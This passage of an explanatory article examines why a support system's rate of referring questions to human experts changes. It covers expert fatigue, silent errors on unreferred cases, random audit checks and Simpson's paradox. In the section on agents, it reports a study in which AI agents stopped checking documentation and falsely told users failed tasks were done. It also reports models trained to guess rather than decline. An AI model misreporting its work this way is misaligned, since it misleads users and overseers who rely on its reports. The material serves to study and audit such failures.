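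The number of similar cases needed to settle which answer is more likely grows with one over the square of the margin. A 10% margin takes roughly 100 cases, and a 2% margin takes roughly 2,500. If the answers are exactly tied, no number of cases is enough, and the system keeps asking.

This leads to a bound with two parts. For any ε, the number of queries is at most about

T(ε) + C/ε²

where T(ε) is the number of cases with a margin of at most ε, and C depends on how complicated the candidate models are. What happens to the query rate depends on T(ε):

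- If every case has a margin above 10%, T(ε) is zero for ε = 10%. With C = 100, the system makes at most about 10,000 queries, which is 1% of a million cases or 0.01% of 100 million.
- If the share of cases with a margin below ε is proportional to ε, total queries on a stationary stream grow roughly as T^(2/3). The query rate therefore tends to zero, but only slowly, as in Huang and colleagues' example with the same growth.
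- If 3% of cases are exact ties, T(ε) is at least 3% of all cases for every ε, so the bound on the query rate never falls below 3%.

In tasks with several steps, the bound counts only the near-ties that a noise-free expert would run into. Any other ambiguous situations the system gets into through its own mistakes do not add to the first part of the bound.

Requests about ties are useless in this model because the system has to commit to its own answer before it asks, and the expert's reply is itself a random draw from the same probabilities. The proof implies that the system could avoid the floor by not asking once its uncertainty is below a fixed level. The number of queries would then stay bounded, up to logarithmic factors, but the system would have a small, permanent loss on near-ties.

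Support staff can often resolve messages that are ambiguous to the software. When a customer writes only "it still doesn't work", the staff can look up what the customer bought or ask.

### An expert who gets tired

The best query rate depends on the expert as well as the software. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies tasks where the right answers stay the same but the expert's accuracy changes. Asking carries no penalty in the paper's model, so the best policy is to ask whenever the expert's current chance of being right is at least as high as the software's.

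Suppose the software has a 97% chance of being right on 60% of questions, a 90% chance on another 25%, and a 70% chance on the remaining 15%, while the staff's accuracy is the same on every question.

| Staff | Accuracy of the staff | Best query rate | Accuracy of the whole desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 95% | 40% | 96.2% |
| Tired | 85% | 15% | 93.5% |
| Absent | – | 0% | 91.2% |

The query rate drops from 40% to 15% as the staff tire, although the software has learned nothing and customers get worse answers. Asking less is still the right response. If the software kept sending 40% of questions to the tired staff, accuracy would be 92.2%.

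Changes of this size do occur. Mou and colleagues cite an experiment by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. Mou and colleagues also looked at a record of people labelling small photographs. Nine of them had passed the attention checks, yet their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

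For their main test, they simulated three experts whose accuracy followed the curves of real people from that record over a series of 50 photographs. One system used the same query rule throughout. Another used a network that tracked its position in the series and whether the expert's latest known answer was right. This network queried the expert less often when the expert's accuracy dropped. It raised overall accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% with the first expert, from 91.5% to 93.7% with the second and from 93.9% to 94.8% with the third. When they replayed the real people's answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

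In a second test, on chest X-rays, the simulated radiologist got worse over each working day and partly recovered after midday breaks. The time-aware system handled more cases itself as the radiologist tired, while the ordinary one asked for help at an almost constant rate. The time-aware system also separated images with and without a given finding more reliably, scoring 0.836 to the ordinary system's 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain with a real radiologist could be smaller.

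Experts can also improve with practice, which raises the best query rate. Mou and colleagues simulated this with a moderator who judged offensive tweets. The time-aware system reached 93.9% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary one.

The network learns about the expert's accuracy only when it asks. In the photograph test this hardly mattered, because the experts followed the same pattern in training and testing. Withholding all feedback on the expert reduced performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But as Mou and colleagues point out, a system that rarely asks cannot detect that the expert has recovered. At the support desk, if the staff's accuracy fell to 65% one afternoon, the software would stop asking altogether. Unless it accounted for people recovering overnight, it would have no basis for starting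 again in the morning.

### Experts who come and go

The expert's working hours limit the query rate. If the staff work 40 of the 168 hours in a week, and if questions arrive evenly and cannot wait, the weekly query rate cannot exceed 24%. Hiring a night shift could raise the rate even while the software was improving.

Dang and colleagues designed a system for experts whose availability and accuracy change from case to case. They tested it on 100,000 news articles with four possible topics and three simulated experts. At the start, each expert knew two of the topics and guessed on the others. During the test, each gradually switched to a different pair of topics. The system's accuracy still rose, and the experts it chose were usually right.

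To detect such changes, the system sometimes picks at random from its own four answers and the available experts. The chance of a random pick was 50% for the first 400 cases and fell to about 3% by the end. By then, when all three experts were available, each one received a random request only about once in 220 cases. The system could therefore take a few hundred cases to detect that an expert it had stopped consulting had improved, and in a longer test the delay would keep growing. If experts never stop changing, a system that has to detect changes within a fixed time must keep asking at some minimum rate.

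Dang and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), but this does not mean that requests become rarer. They measure regret against the best fixed strategy, which may be to consult an expert on every case, in which case a system that matches it would have a query rate of 100%.

Learning how to use an expert's answers can also raise the best query rate, as in the weather example from Montreuil and colleagues. Suppose the system's own temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 4, and consulting an expert adds a penalty of 1. The expert's forecasts are always 3 degrees too high and also have a random error with an average square of 1.

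- Without correction, the expert's squared error is 9 + 1 = 10, so it is never worth asking.
- With half of the bias removed, the squared error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Adding the fee gives 4.25, which is still slightly too much.
- With all of the bias removed, the squared error is 1 and the total cost is 2, so it is always worth asking.

The best query rate goes from 0% to 100% even though the weather and the expert have not changed. Montreuil and colleagues' system keeps each expert's corrections while that expert is away, so it does not have to start again when the expert returns. On four test streams, it had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

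### Whether the floor lies in the task or in the model

When a query rate levels off, the remaining requests may be unavoidable, or the software may not be good enough. The theory does not separate these explanations. In the bound by Amin and colleagues, for example, η is the lowest error that the *available* models can reach. A poor choice of models raises η just as noisy answers do.

In their experiments with simple linear models and a query rate fixed at 20%, the error on kept cases was 0.02% on one data set and 34% on HIGGS, a particle physics data set. Either the recorded measurements in HIGGS do not determine the right answers or a linear model is too simple to find them, and results from linear models alone cannot show which.

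A support desk can investigate by sampling the questions that the software still refers to staff. Two rested staff members answer each question independently, first with only the information the software had and then with access to the customer's account.

| With the software's information only | With the account as well | Likely reason for the request | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | They agree | The model is too weak or has had too little training | A better model or more answers |
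| They disagree | They agree | The software lacks information | Access to the account |
| They disagree | They disagree | The question has no settled answer | A clearer company policy |

Only the last row describes a minimum rate set by the task itself. The staff need to be rested, because tired people also disagree about questions with clear answers. If the two staff members agree with each other but not with the answer stored for the same question a year ago, drift is the likely cause.

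A larger model does not always help, even when the existing one is too simple. In the theory of drift, a richer set of candidate rules requires more answers, some of which will be out of date. Raising d from 10 to 1,000 at the same Δ increases the best memory length from 1,000 answers to 10,000, and √(dΔ) from 1% to 10%. This is a worst-case calculation, and a language model pretrained on a lot of text about return policies may need far fewer answers than expected for its size.

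## Errors on the cases the system keeps

A query rate that keeps falling can be a worse sign than one that levels off, because any question the support software stops referring to an expert could get a wrong answer that no one notices.

### Fewer requests without better answers

Suppose the desk receives 10,000 questions in both January and June. The software sends 2,000 of them to the staff in January and 1,000 in June, so the query rate halves from 20% to 10%. A query budget, a higher penalty for asking, or a lower confidence threshold can cause this drop without any improvement in the software's answers. For example, if a manager lowers the confidence the software needs to answer on its own from 90% to 80%, it sends fewer questions to the staff that same day.

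A shortage of staff can also lower the query rate. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) simulated fraud screening on past transactions, with analysts reviewing everything the software was not authorized to decide. On one stream of card payments, the analysts had to review 46% of transactions on average, but more than 50% in about two-fifths of the simulated hours. In those hours, a company that could review only half of its transactions would have to delay the excess or let the software decide. Letting the software decide would lower the query rate when the analysts had the most to do.

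Training can also make a system overconfident. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that a common way of training language models gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing is never worse than declining to answer. The paper tested leading models of the time on standard questions, telling them that they could decline and that errors carried heavy penalties. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. With a penalty of 100 points for an error, the cost rule would allow an answer only above 99% confidence. A support desk could train its software to do the same by rewarding it for every conversation it closes without staff.

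The software may also learn from its own unchecked answers, as Kozal and Woźniak's system did. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a method in which a model answers a question many times and is then trained to treat its most common answer as correct. If that answer is wrong, training makes it more common. Suppose 11 of 20 attempts agree on a wrong answer before training and 18 of 20 do afterwards. A system that asks for help when agreement is low would ask about this question before training but not after. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that taking the labels from a fixed earlier version of the model made training much more stable, with similar performance. Those labels can still be wrong, but further training does not make them worse.

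### Agents that stop looking things up

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in language-model agents. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stored an event's participants in a field called "attendees" and the other in "guests". An agent completed a task on one version and then received a similar task on the other. Nobody told it about the change, and the service accepted requests in the old form without an error message. An agent that wrote "attendees" when the field was "guests" created an event with no participants.

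Agents could always find the current documentation with one search. They succeeded on 46% of the new tasks with one earlier task of the same kind, 33% with three, and 26% with ten. The share of runs in which the agent searched the documentation before its first change fell from 4% with one earlier task to 0% with ten.

The agents looked things up in documentation rather than asking an expert, so the experiment doesn't measure a query rate. It does show that agents can check less as they gain experience while their results get worse. Agents whose earlier tasks came from the current version also rarely looked anything up, but they succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs. Anyone who saw only the number of look-ups could not have told the two groups apart.

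The agents' own reports did not help identify failures either. In the main test with complete documentation, 348 runs with outdated experience failed, and in 347 of them the agent told the user that the task was done. Checking the stored result worked much better. Of the 97 runs that used the old form and then read back what the service had stored, 94 succeeded. Instructing agents to do this every time raised success from 46% to 91%, but also raised the average number of model calls per task from 4.0 to 6.5.

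Xu and colleagues tested agents on small artificial services, with at most ten earlier tasks and a single silent change each time. Experience was harmful only after a change. When the documentation left out what a number meant, agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded, while agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time.

### What a log of requests leaves out

If the support software stores the draft it held back when it referred a case to staff, anyone can compare that draft with the staff's reply to see whether the referral was needed. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) calls a needless referral an "audit cost" and a wrong prediction that nobody flags an "audit risk". An ordinary log shows only the needless referrals, so a manager who reads it will find plenty of evidence for referring fewer cases and none for referring more.

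Feedback covers only the referred drafts, which the query rule selects because they are doubtful, so their error rate is not a reliable estimate of the error rate among kept answers. The trend among referred drafts can also be misleading. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 drafts referred in January (30%) were wrong. The software then learns that it can answer 1,000 of these questions correctly and stops referring them. The remaining 1,000 referrals still include the 600 wrong drafts, so the error rate among referrals doubles to 60% even though the software has improved.

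*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. In its bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes do not come from a random sample. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem in lending. If loan officers rejected an applicant whom the software would have accepted, no repayment record exists. Without further assumptions, one can only calculate a best case, in which all such applicants would have repaid, and a worst case, in which all would have defaulted. For the 9,000 kept questions, the corresponding range is 0 to 9,000 silent errors.

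The 2026 paper *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives two conditions under which an exact estimate is possible. Among cases with the same recorded information, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of selection. Judges and loan officers may break the first condition by using unrecorded impressions. Support software can satisfy it because everything the software uses can be recorded. However, a fixed confidence threshold breaks the second condition because questions above the threshold have no chance of reaching the staff.

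In medicine, the same problem is called *verification bias*, since doctors mostly verify a screening result when it looks abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
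| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 missed cancers represent about 50 among all patients with normal scans. The corrected detection rate is 67 of 117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that nothing except the scan result affected who had a biopsy. If doctors chose patients with symptoms, 50 is probably too high. Customer complaints have the same weakness as a measure of silent errors, because customers who notice a mistake are not a random sample of those who receive one.

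Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found it, unrecognized, in 26% of them.

### Estimating silent errors from random checks

Unlike the lender, the support desk can still ask the staff about a question the software has already answered. In a *random check*, the software sends a kept case to the staff with a known probability, so confident answers also have some chance of review.

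Suppose the software selects each of June's 9,000 kept cases for a check with a probability of 2%. It selects 180, and the staff find 9 wrong answers among them. Each error had a 1 in 50 chance of being checked, so each one found represents about 50. The estimate is therefore 9 × 50 = 450 silent errors, or 5% of kept cases. This is called an *inverse-probability estimate* because it divides the number of errors found by the probability of a check.

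Chance could easily have produced 6 or 13 errors in the 180 checks instead of 9. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2.7% to 9.2%, or roughly 240 to 830 silent errors. Four times as many checks would make the interval about half as wide. For example, 36 errors in 720 checks would give an interval of about 330 to 620 silent errors.

Detecting a change takes many more checks than detecting a problem. The desk needs about 430 checks in each of the two months to have an 80% chance of noticing that the silent error rate has risen from 5% to 10%. It needs about 8,100 in each month, nearly all of the kept cases, to have the same chance of noticing a rise from 5% to 6%.

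The estimate also depends on how the desk carries out the checks:

- A program has to make the random draw. If staff choose which answers to look at, nobody knows the probabilities.
- The log has to store the probability that applied at the time, because it may change later.
- The staff should answer before they see the software's reply, which might otherwise influence them.
- Random checks need their own column in the log. June's staff handled 1,000 queries and 180 checks, and adding the checks to the query rate would make the software look more dependent than it is.

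The random queries in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm can double as checks if the log stores what the agent would have done without asking.

Staff mistakes matter more here than for ordinary queries. If the software is wrong on 2% of kept cases and the staff on 3%, the two will disagree on nearly 5%, and counting each disagreement as a silent error will give more than twice the true number. A second staff member can settle the few disagreements with little extra work, but this won't reveal cases where the software and the first reviewer made the same mistake.

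Checks take staff time, but they can also save it. In Deng's simulations, the software could decide a range of cases only if random checks had shown that its error rate there was low enough. On a stream of online payments, checking 5% of cases left analysts with 27.0% of all cases to review, including the checks. Checking 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the software was allowed to decide more cases. Checking 30% raised it to 37.6%, mostly because of the checks.

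### Checking some cases more often than others

Errors are usually more common just above the confidence threshold than among the most confident answers, so it seems sensible to check more cases there. The estimated error rate stays valid if it accounts for each case's probability of being checked.

Suppose the desk checks 1% of its 8,000 most confident kept cases and 10% of the other 1,000. That again makes 180 checks, and the staff find 9 errors, 2 in the large group and 7 in the small one. Each error found in the large group represents 100 errors, and each one in the small group represents 10, so the correct estimate is 2 × 100 + 7 × 10 = 270 silent errors. A plain average would give 5%, or 450 silent errors, as before.

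Whether this plan beats uniform checks depends on where the errors are. If the large group contains 200 silent errors and the small one 70, the unequal plan's estimate will typically be off by about 143, compared with about 115 for 180 uniform checks. If the large group contains 20 errors and the small one 250, the unequal plan's estimate will typically be off by about 65, which is clearly better than uniform checks.

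Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, developed a general version of this method. It also uses a model's predictions for the cases nobody checks. Applied to silent errors, each kept case contributes

f + (Y − f) · ξ/π

to the total. Here f is the predicted chance that the answer is wrong, π is the probability of a check, and ξ is 1 if the case was checked and 0 if not. Y is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, and it matters only for checked cases.

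Take an answer with f = 2% and π = 1%. If nobody checks it, it contributes 0.02. If a check finds it wrong, it contributes 0.02 + 0.98 × 100 = 98.02, and if a check finds it right, it contributes 0.02 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.98. The average over the random draw is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 98.02 = 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The total is therefore correct on average even if the predictions are poor. Better predictions only make it more precise, so a desk can safely use confidence scores from software that may be overconfident.

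Zrnic and Candès show that the best plan is to check each prediction with a probability proportional to the typical size of its error. In the example with 200 and 70 errors, the desk should check the small group only about 1.6 times as often as the large one, instead of ten times. In some of their experiments, the method needed over 80% fewer labels than classical methods that use no model.

They also prove a version for a model that keeps learning during the checks. The predictions and probabilities for each case may depend on everything that happened before it, but not on that case's own answer. They must also eventually stabilize for the confidence interval to be valid.

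Poor uncertainty scores can turn the gain into a loss. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that they can lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals. The worst case is a confident wrong answer that had a tiny probability of being checked, because it adds a huge number to the total if it is found. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their plan with uniform checks, in equal parts by default while the model is still learning. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) instead learn from data how strongly the probabilities should follow the scores.

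*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for auditing at the end of the month, when all the kept cases are available at once. The method picks each case to check from everything still unchecked and updates its predictions after each answer. Because it looks for doubtful cases, a plain average of the answers could be badly biased. The paper instead uses a weighted estimate that is correct on average for any number of checks. Across eight data sets, the method was usually more efficient than the one-by-one method of Zrnic and Candès, but comparisons with simpler methods, including uniform checks, showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes makes results worse.

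A desk that suspects the system is overconfident should probably start with uniform checks. It is most worried about errors on confident answers, and a plan based on confidence checks those answers least.

### What a clean record can prove

Sometimes the checks find no errors. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons of the *rule of three* for such cases. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

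If 1% of answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make that result even less likely, so 300 checks without an error suggest a rate of no more than about 1%. But 1% of 9,000 kept cases is still 90 wrong answers a month.

This is a serious limitation when errors are rare and harmful. Suppose the cloud storage company wants to show that its software wrongly deletes a customer's files in fewer than 1 in 10,000 kept cases. It would need about 30,000 checks without any such error. At 180 checks a month, that would take almost 14 years, during which the software and the questions would change many times.

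Random checks also find a deletion error only after the software has made it. If only 50 of the 9,000 kept cases involve deleting files, a 2% check would cover about one of them. Asking the staff about all 50 beforehand would add only half a percentage point to the query rate. For rare actions with severe consequences, requiring approval every time makes more sense than relying on a low measured error rate.

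Corrected estimates based on very few errors can change a lot if one more error is found. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of the 435 participants had the definitive examination. The study found no missed cases and reported that the test caught 100% of cases. Cronin and Vickers calculated that one missed case would have lowered the corrected figure to 70%.

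Old checks also lose value if the error rate can change. Deng proves that no record of past checks can guarantee the current error rate unless one assumes some limit on how much it has changed. If the desk wants 95% confidence that its error rate is at most α, and the rate may have risen by up to ρ since the checks, the number of clean checks it needs is

log(0.05) / log(1 − (α − ρ))

With α = 1% and no change in the error rate, it takes 299 old checks. If the rate may have risen by half a percentage point, it takes 598. If it may have risen by a full point, no number of old checks is enough.

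In Deng's simulations on the online payments, the limit was 2% fraud among approved payments. The software could decide 84% of cases if the error rate was assumed constant, but only 5% after allowing for a rise of 0.05 percentage points per day.

### Comparing two dates at the same level of silent error

Any system can query the expert less often by accepting more silent errors. A fair comparison between January and June therefore uses the query rate each version would need to keep silent errors at the same level.

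Suppose the desk has made enough checks to know that there were 200 silent errors in January, when the query rate was 20%, and 450 in June, when it was 10%. To get back to 200 in June, the staff would have to take over some of the kept cases, starting with those where the software was least confident. How many depends on where the errors are:

| Where June's 450 silent errors are | Extra questions for the staff | June's query rate with 200 silent errors |
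|---|---|---|
| 250 are among the 500 least confident kept cases | 500 | 15% |
| 250 are among the 1,000 least confident kept cases | 1,000 | 20% |
| They are spread evenly over all 9,000 kept cases | 5,000 | 60% |

If the answer is 15%, the software has improved, but the improvement explains only half of the fall from 20% to 10%. If it is 20%, the June version is no better than January's, and the desk has only loosened its threshold. If it is 60%, the June version is much worse, because its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. The ordinary log would look the same in all three cases.

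The calculation assumes that the staff are always right and that the questions were equally difficult in both months. If the difficulty changed, the desk can run both versions on the same stored questions. The desk also has to decide whether to hold constant the number of silent errors per 10,000 questions, as in the table, or the error rate on kept cases.

To make this comparison, the log must record the software's confidence and draft for every question, including the referred ones. The staff's replies to referred questions then show how many errors a looser threshold would have caused, and the random checks show how many a tighter one would have prevented. A 2% check covers only about 20 of the 1,000 least confident kept cases, so extra checks of those cases are useful. The desk should also choose a short list of thresholds before it looks at the errors, because if it searches for the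 best result afterwards, it may pick a threshold that looks good by luck. Deng handles this by fixing up to 40 thresholds for each kind of decision in advance and requiring stronger evidence for each.

In simulations, Deng compared two fraud models with the same limits on errors. Excluding random checks, the stronger model left 16% of online payments to the analysts, and the weaker one left 64%. For card payments, the shares were closer, at 33% and 47%.

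Two versions that need the same query rate may still refer different cases to experts. For example, the June software might handle refunds better and billing questions worse than the other version, and the overall rate would not show the difference.

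## Separating learning from a change in the cases

A change in the mix of cases can raise or lower the overall query rate even if the software treats every question the same way as before. To find out what learning has contributed, the support desk can compare query rates within groups of similar questions or run an old version of the software on new questions.

### One rate made up of several

If s is a group's share of all cases and q is the query rate within that group, the overall query rate is

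Q = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + s₃q₃ + …

with one term for each group. Suppose the desk sorts its questions into routine and complex ones and compares its first two years:

| Kind of question | Share, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Query rate, year 1 | Query rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Complex | 10% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 15% | 19% |

The overall query rate rises from 15% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%) to 19% (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40%), even though the software queries the expert less often about both routine and complex questions. The rate rises because complex questions have become four times as common and still trigger queries far more often than routine ones.

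Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two data centres. One handled 40 of 50 requests successfully, and a minute later 45 of 50. The other went from 10 of 20 to 55 of 100. Both improved, but the overall success rate fell from 71% to 67% because the weaker centre received five times as many requests as before.

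### Dividing the change between rates and mix

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting the difference between two overall rates into a part that comes from the groups' own rates and a part that comes from their shares. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formula. For each group,

- the rate part is the group's average share over the two periods times the change in its rate, and
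- the mix part is the group's average rate times the change in its share.

For routine questions, the average share is 75% and the query rate fell by 5 points, so the rate part is −3.75 points. The full calculation for the desk looks like this:

| Kind of question | Rate part (points) | Mix part (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.75 × (−5) = −3.75 | 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.25 |
| Complex | 0.25 × (−20) = −5.00 | 50 × 0.3 = +15.00 |
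| Total | −8.75 | +12.75 |

Learning lowered the query rate by 8.75 points and the harder mix of questions raised it by 12.75, which together give the observed rise of 4 points. The mix figures for complex and routine questions make sense only when added together, because complex questions cannot gain share unless routine ones lose it.

The desk can credit the 8.75 points to learning only if nothing else lowered the rates within the groups. A looser threshold or a smaller query budget would also lower those rates. The desk also has to know that silent errors did not rise.

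Kitagawa's method uses averages because the estimated effect of learning depends on whether the rates or the mix is changed first. If the rates change first and the old mix is kept, the overall rate drops from 15% to 8.5%, and the new mix then adds 10.5 points. If the mix changes first, the overall rate rises from 15% to 30%, and the new rates then remove 11 points. The reduction attributed to learning is therefore either 6.5 or 11 points, and Kitagawa's averages give the midpoint, 8.75.

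Some methods fix the order in which they consider possible explanations. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) examines credit scores that have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. It checks whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the decline, then whether a shift in their recorded characteristics does, and attributes any remaining decline to the model. Applying this order to the support desk would attribute the full 11 points to learning.

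Zhou and colleagues use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change, so they don't have to choose one order. With two factors, mix and rates, this gives the same result as Kitagawa's formula. Their method works with the underlying counts, such as successes and requests in each data centre, and can handle measures more complicated than a ratio.

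A desk may want to separate the effects of more than two factors, such as the kind of question, the customer's country and the time of day. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives formulas for any number of factors and periods. It also warns against confusing this analysis with regression. Whether a question is about customs may predict very well whether the system asks for help, but if customs questions made up the same share of the stream in both years, that share cannot explain why the overall rate changed.

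Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method needs only the shares and rates, not the individual records. An outsider could therefore apply it to a company's published summary, as long as the summary gives each group's share and rate.

### Holding the mix fixed

*Direct standardization* estimates what the query rate would have been each year if the mix of cases had stayed the same. The desk picks one mix and applies each year's group rates to it. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in populations with different age distributions.

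| Fixed mix (routine/complex) | With year 1's rates | With year 2's rates | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10, as in year 1 | 15% | 8.5% | −6.5 |
| 75/25, the average | 22.5% | 13.75% | −8.75 |
| 60/40, as in year 2 | 30% | 19% | −11 |

A standardized rate is convenient for a long record because the desk can plot it month by month using the same mix of cases. But the size of the fall depends on the mix chosen, so anyone who publishes such a rate should name the mix and keep using it.

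In this example, the standardized query rate falls under every mix because both groups improved. If the query rate for complex questions had instead risen from 60% to 80%, the standardized rate would have fallen from 15% to 12.5% under the 90/10 mix but risen from 30% to 35% under the 60/40 mix. In such cases, the group rates are more informative than any single standardized figure.

Standardization also requires every group to exist in both periods. Suppose 10% of this year's questions concern a new product that did not exist last year, and the software asks for help on about half of them. Its query rate on all other questions fell from 15% to 12%. The overall rate is now 15.8%, which is 3.8 points higher than it would be without the new product. The new product has no earlier rate, so the desk cannot tell from these figures whether the software has become better or worse at handling it.

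Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the increase in a model's errors on new data into three terms. One term compares the old and new data directly, but only on cases that are reasonably common in both. The other two cover the shift from the old data to these shared cases and the shift from the shared cases to the new data. In one example, a model predicted employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. If the shift from the shared cases to the Maryland data accounted for much of the drop, that would mean Maryland has many people of kinds that are rare in West Virginia and that the model handles badly. The remedy would be to collect data on those people.

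### Why success brings harder cases

The case mix often changes because a system works well. When the software handles routine returns reliably, managers start sending it billing disputes, and customers try longer and odder questions. Companies with driverless taxis or delivery robots also expose their systems to new kinds of cases when they expand into new areas.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports such a shift among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while operating software, analysing data and writing documents took up more of the total. The estimated value of the average session, based on what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. Higher-value work is probably also harder, though it need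 not be.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked its users for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the product kept changing. Anthropic says it could measure only the combined effect of these changes.

A shift toward easier cases makes a system look better than it is. The *Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) found that personal use of Anthropic's general chat service rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. School holidays explain some of the change, but new sign-ups also brought in more casual users with simpler requests. The average education needed to understand the messages fell slightly, from 12.2 years to 11.9. A support desk with a similar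 influx would query its experts less often even if its system had learned nothing.

If the desk's two years had come in the reverse order, the overall query rate would have been misleading. It would have fallen from 19% to 15%, even though the software had got worse at both routine and complex questions. The query rate would have risen from 5% to 10% on routine questions and from 40% to 60% on complex ones, but complex questions would have fallen from 40% to 10% of the stream.

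The cases can also shift without any success or expansion, because people's interests change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on users' messages from one period with models trained on later messages. The more months separated the two periods, the more the messages differed and the worse the older models performed relative to the newer ones.

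### What groups can hide

Grouping questions removes the effect of the case mix only if the questions in each group stay about as hard over time. Suppose half of the desk's complex questions in year 1 were about customs, with a query rate of 80%, and half were billing disputes, with a rate of 40%, which together give the 60% in the first table. If the company then stopped shipping abroad, only the billing disputes would remain, and the rate for complex questions would drop to 40% without any learning. Kitagawa's formula would still count 5 points of this as an improvement.

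Anthropic's figures on Claude Code suggest that such hidden shifts are common. Building, operating and fixing tasks each rose in value by about a third or more, so comparing October's fixing tasks with April's would still compare lower-value work with higher-value work.

Finer groups can change a comparison considerably. On the chat service, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. When Anthropic compared only conversations about the same narrow task, the gap shrank to about 3 points. When it also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points. But finer groups contain fewer cases, so their rates vary more by chance, and more of them have no cases in one of the periods.

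An average can also hide a large drop in a model's performance for one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The loss of accuracy could fall entirely on one small group of patients. Their method tests whether performance has dropped by more than a set tolerance in any group above a minimum size. It tests separately for drops due to changes in the mix of patients and drops due to changes in the outcomes of similar patients. Experts choose the minimum size and the tolerance beforehand to avoid alarms over trivial differences.

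Redefining the groups partway through the record can make the software appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose that in year 1, 900 routine questions led to 90 queries and 100 complex questions led to 60. The desk then relabels 100 of the harder routine questions, which had led to 50 queries, as complex. The query rate falls from 10% to 5% for routine questions (40 of 800) and from 60% to 55% for complex ones (110 of 200), although the questions and the software's decisions are the same. Kitagawa's formula would give a 5-point fall from learning, offset by a 5-point rise from harder cases.

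The desk can prevent this by sorting both years' questions with the same program. The program must not use the software's own confidence score. Under a simple threshold rule, the software asks for help with every question that scores below the threshold and none that scores above it, so the query rate within each score group is always 100% or 0%. If the software learned and became more confident, the formula would count the whole improvement as a change in the case mix.

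The desk should also choose its groups before it looks at the results. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) shows how to search for a division that reverses a conclusion. In its example, 41 of 100 male applicants and 29 of 100 female applicants gained admission. Someone can divide the applicants so that the apparent bias disappears, then look for a plausible description of the groups. A company that wanted to show progress could search its question categories in the same way.

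### Running the old version on the new cases

*Replay* avoids groups altogether. The desk keeps a copy of an old version of the software, runs it on the questions that came in later and counts how many it would have sent to the staff. Suppose this gives the following:

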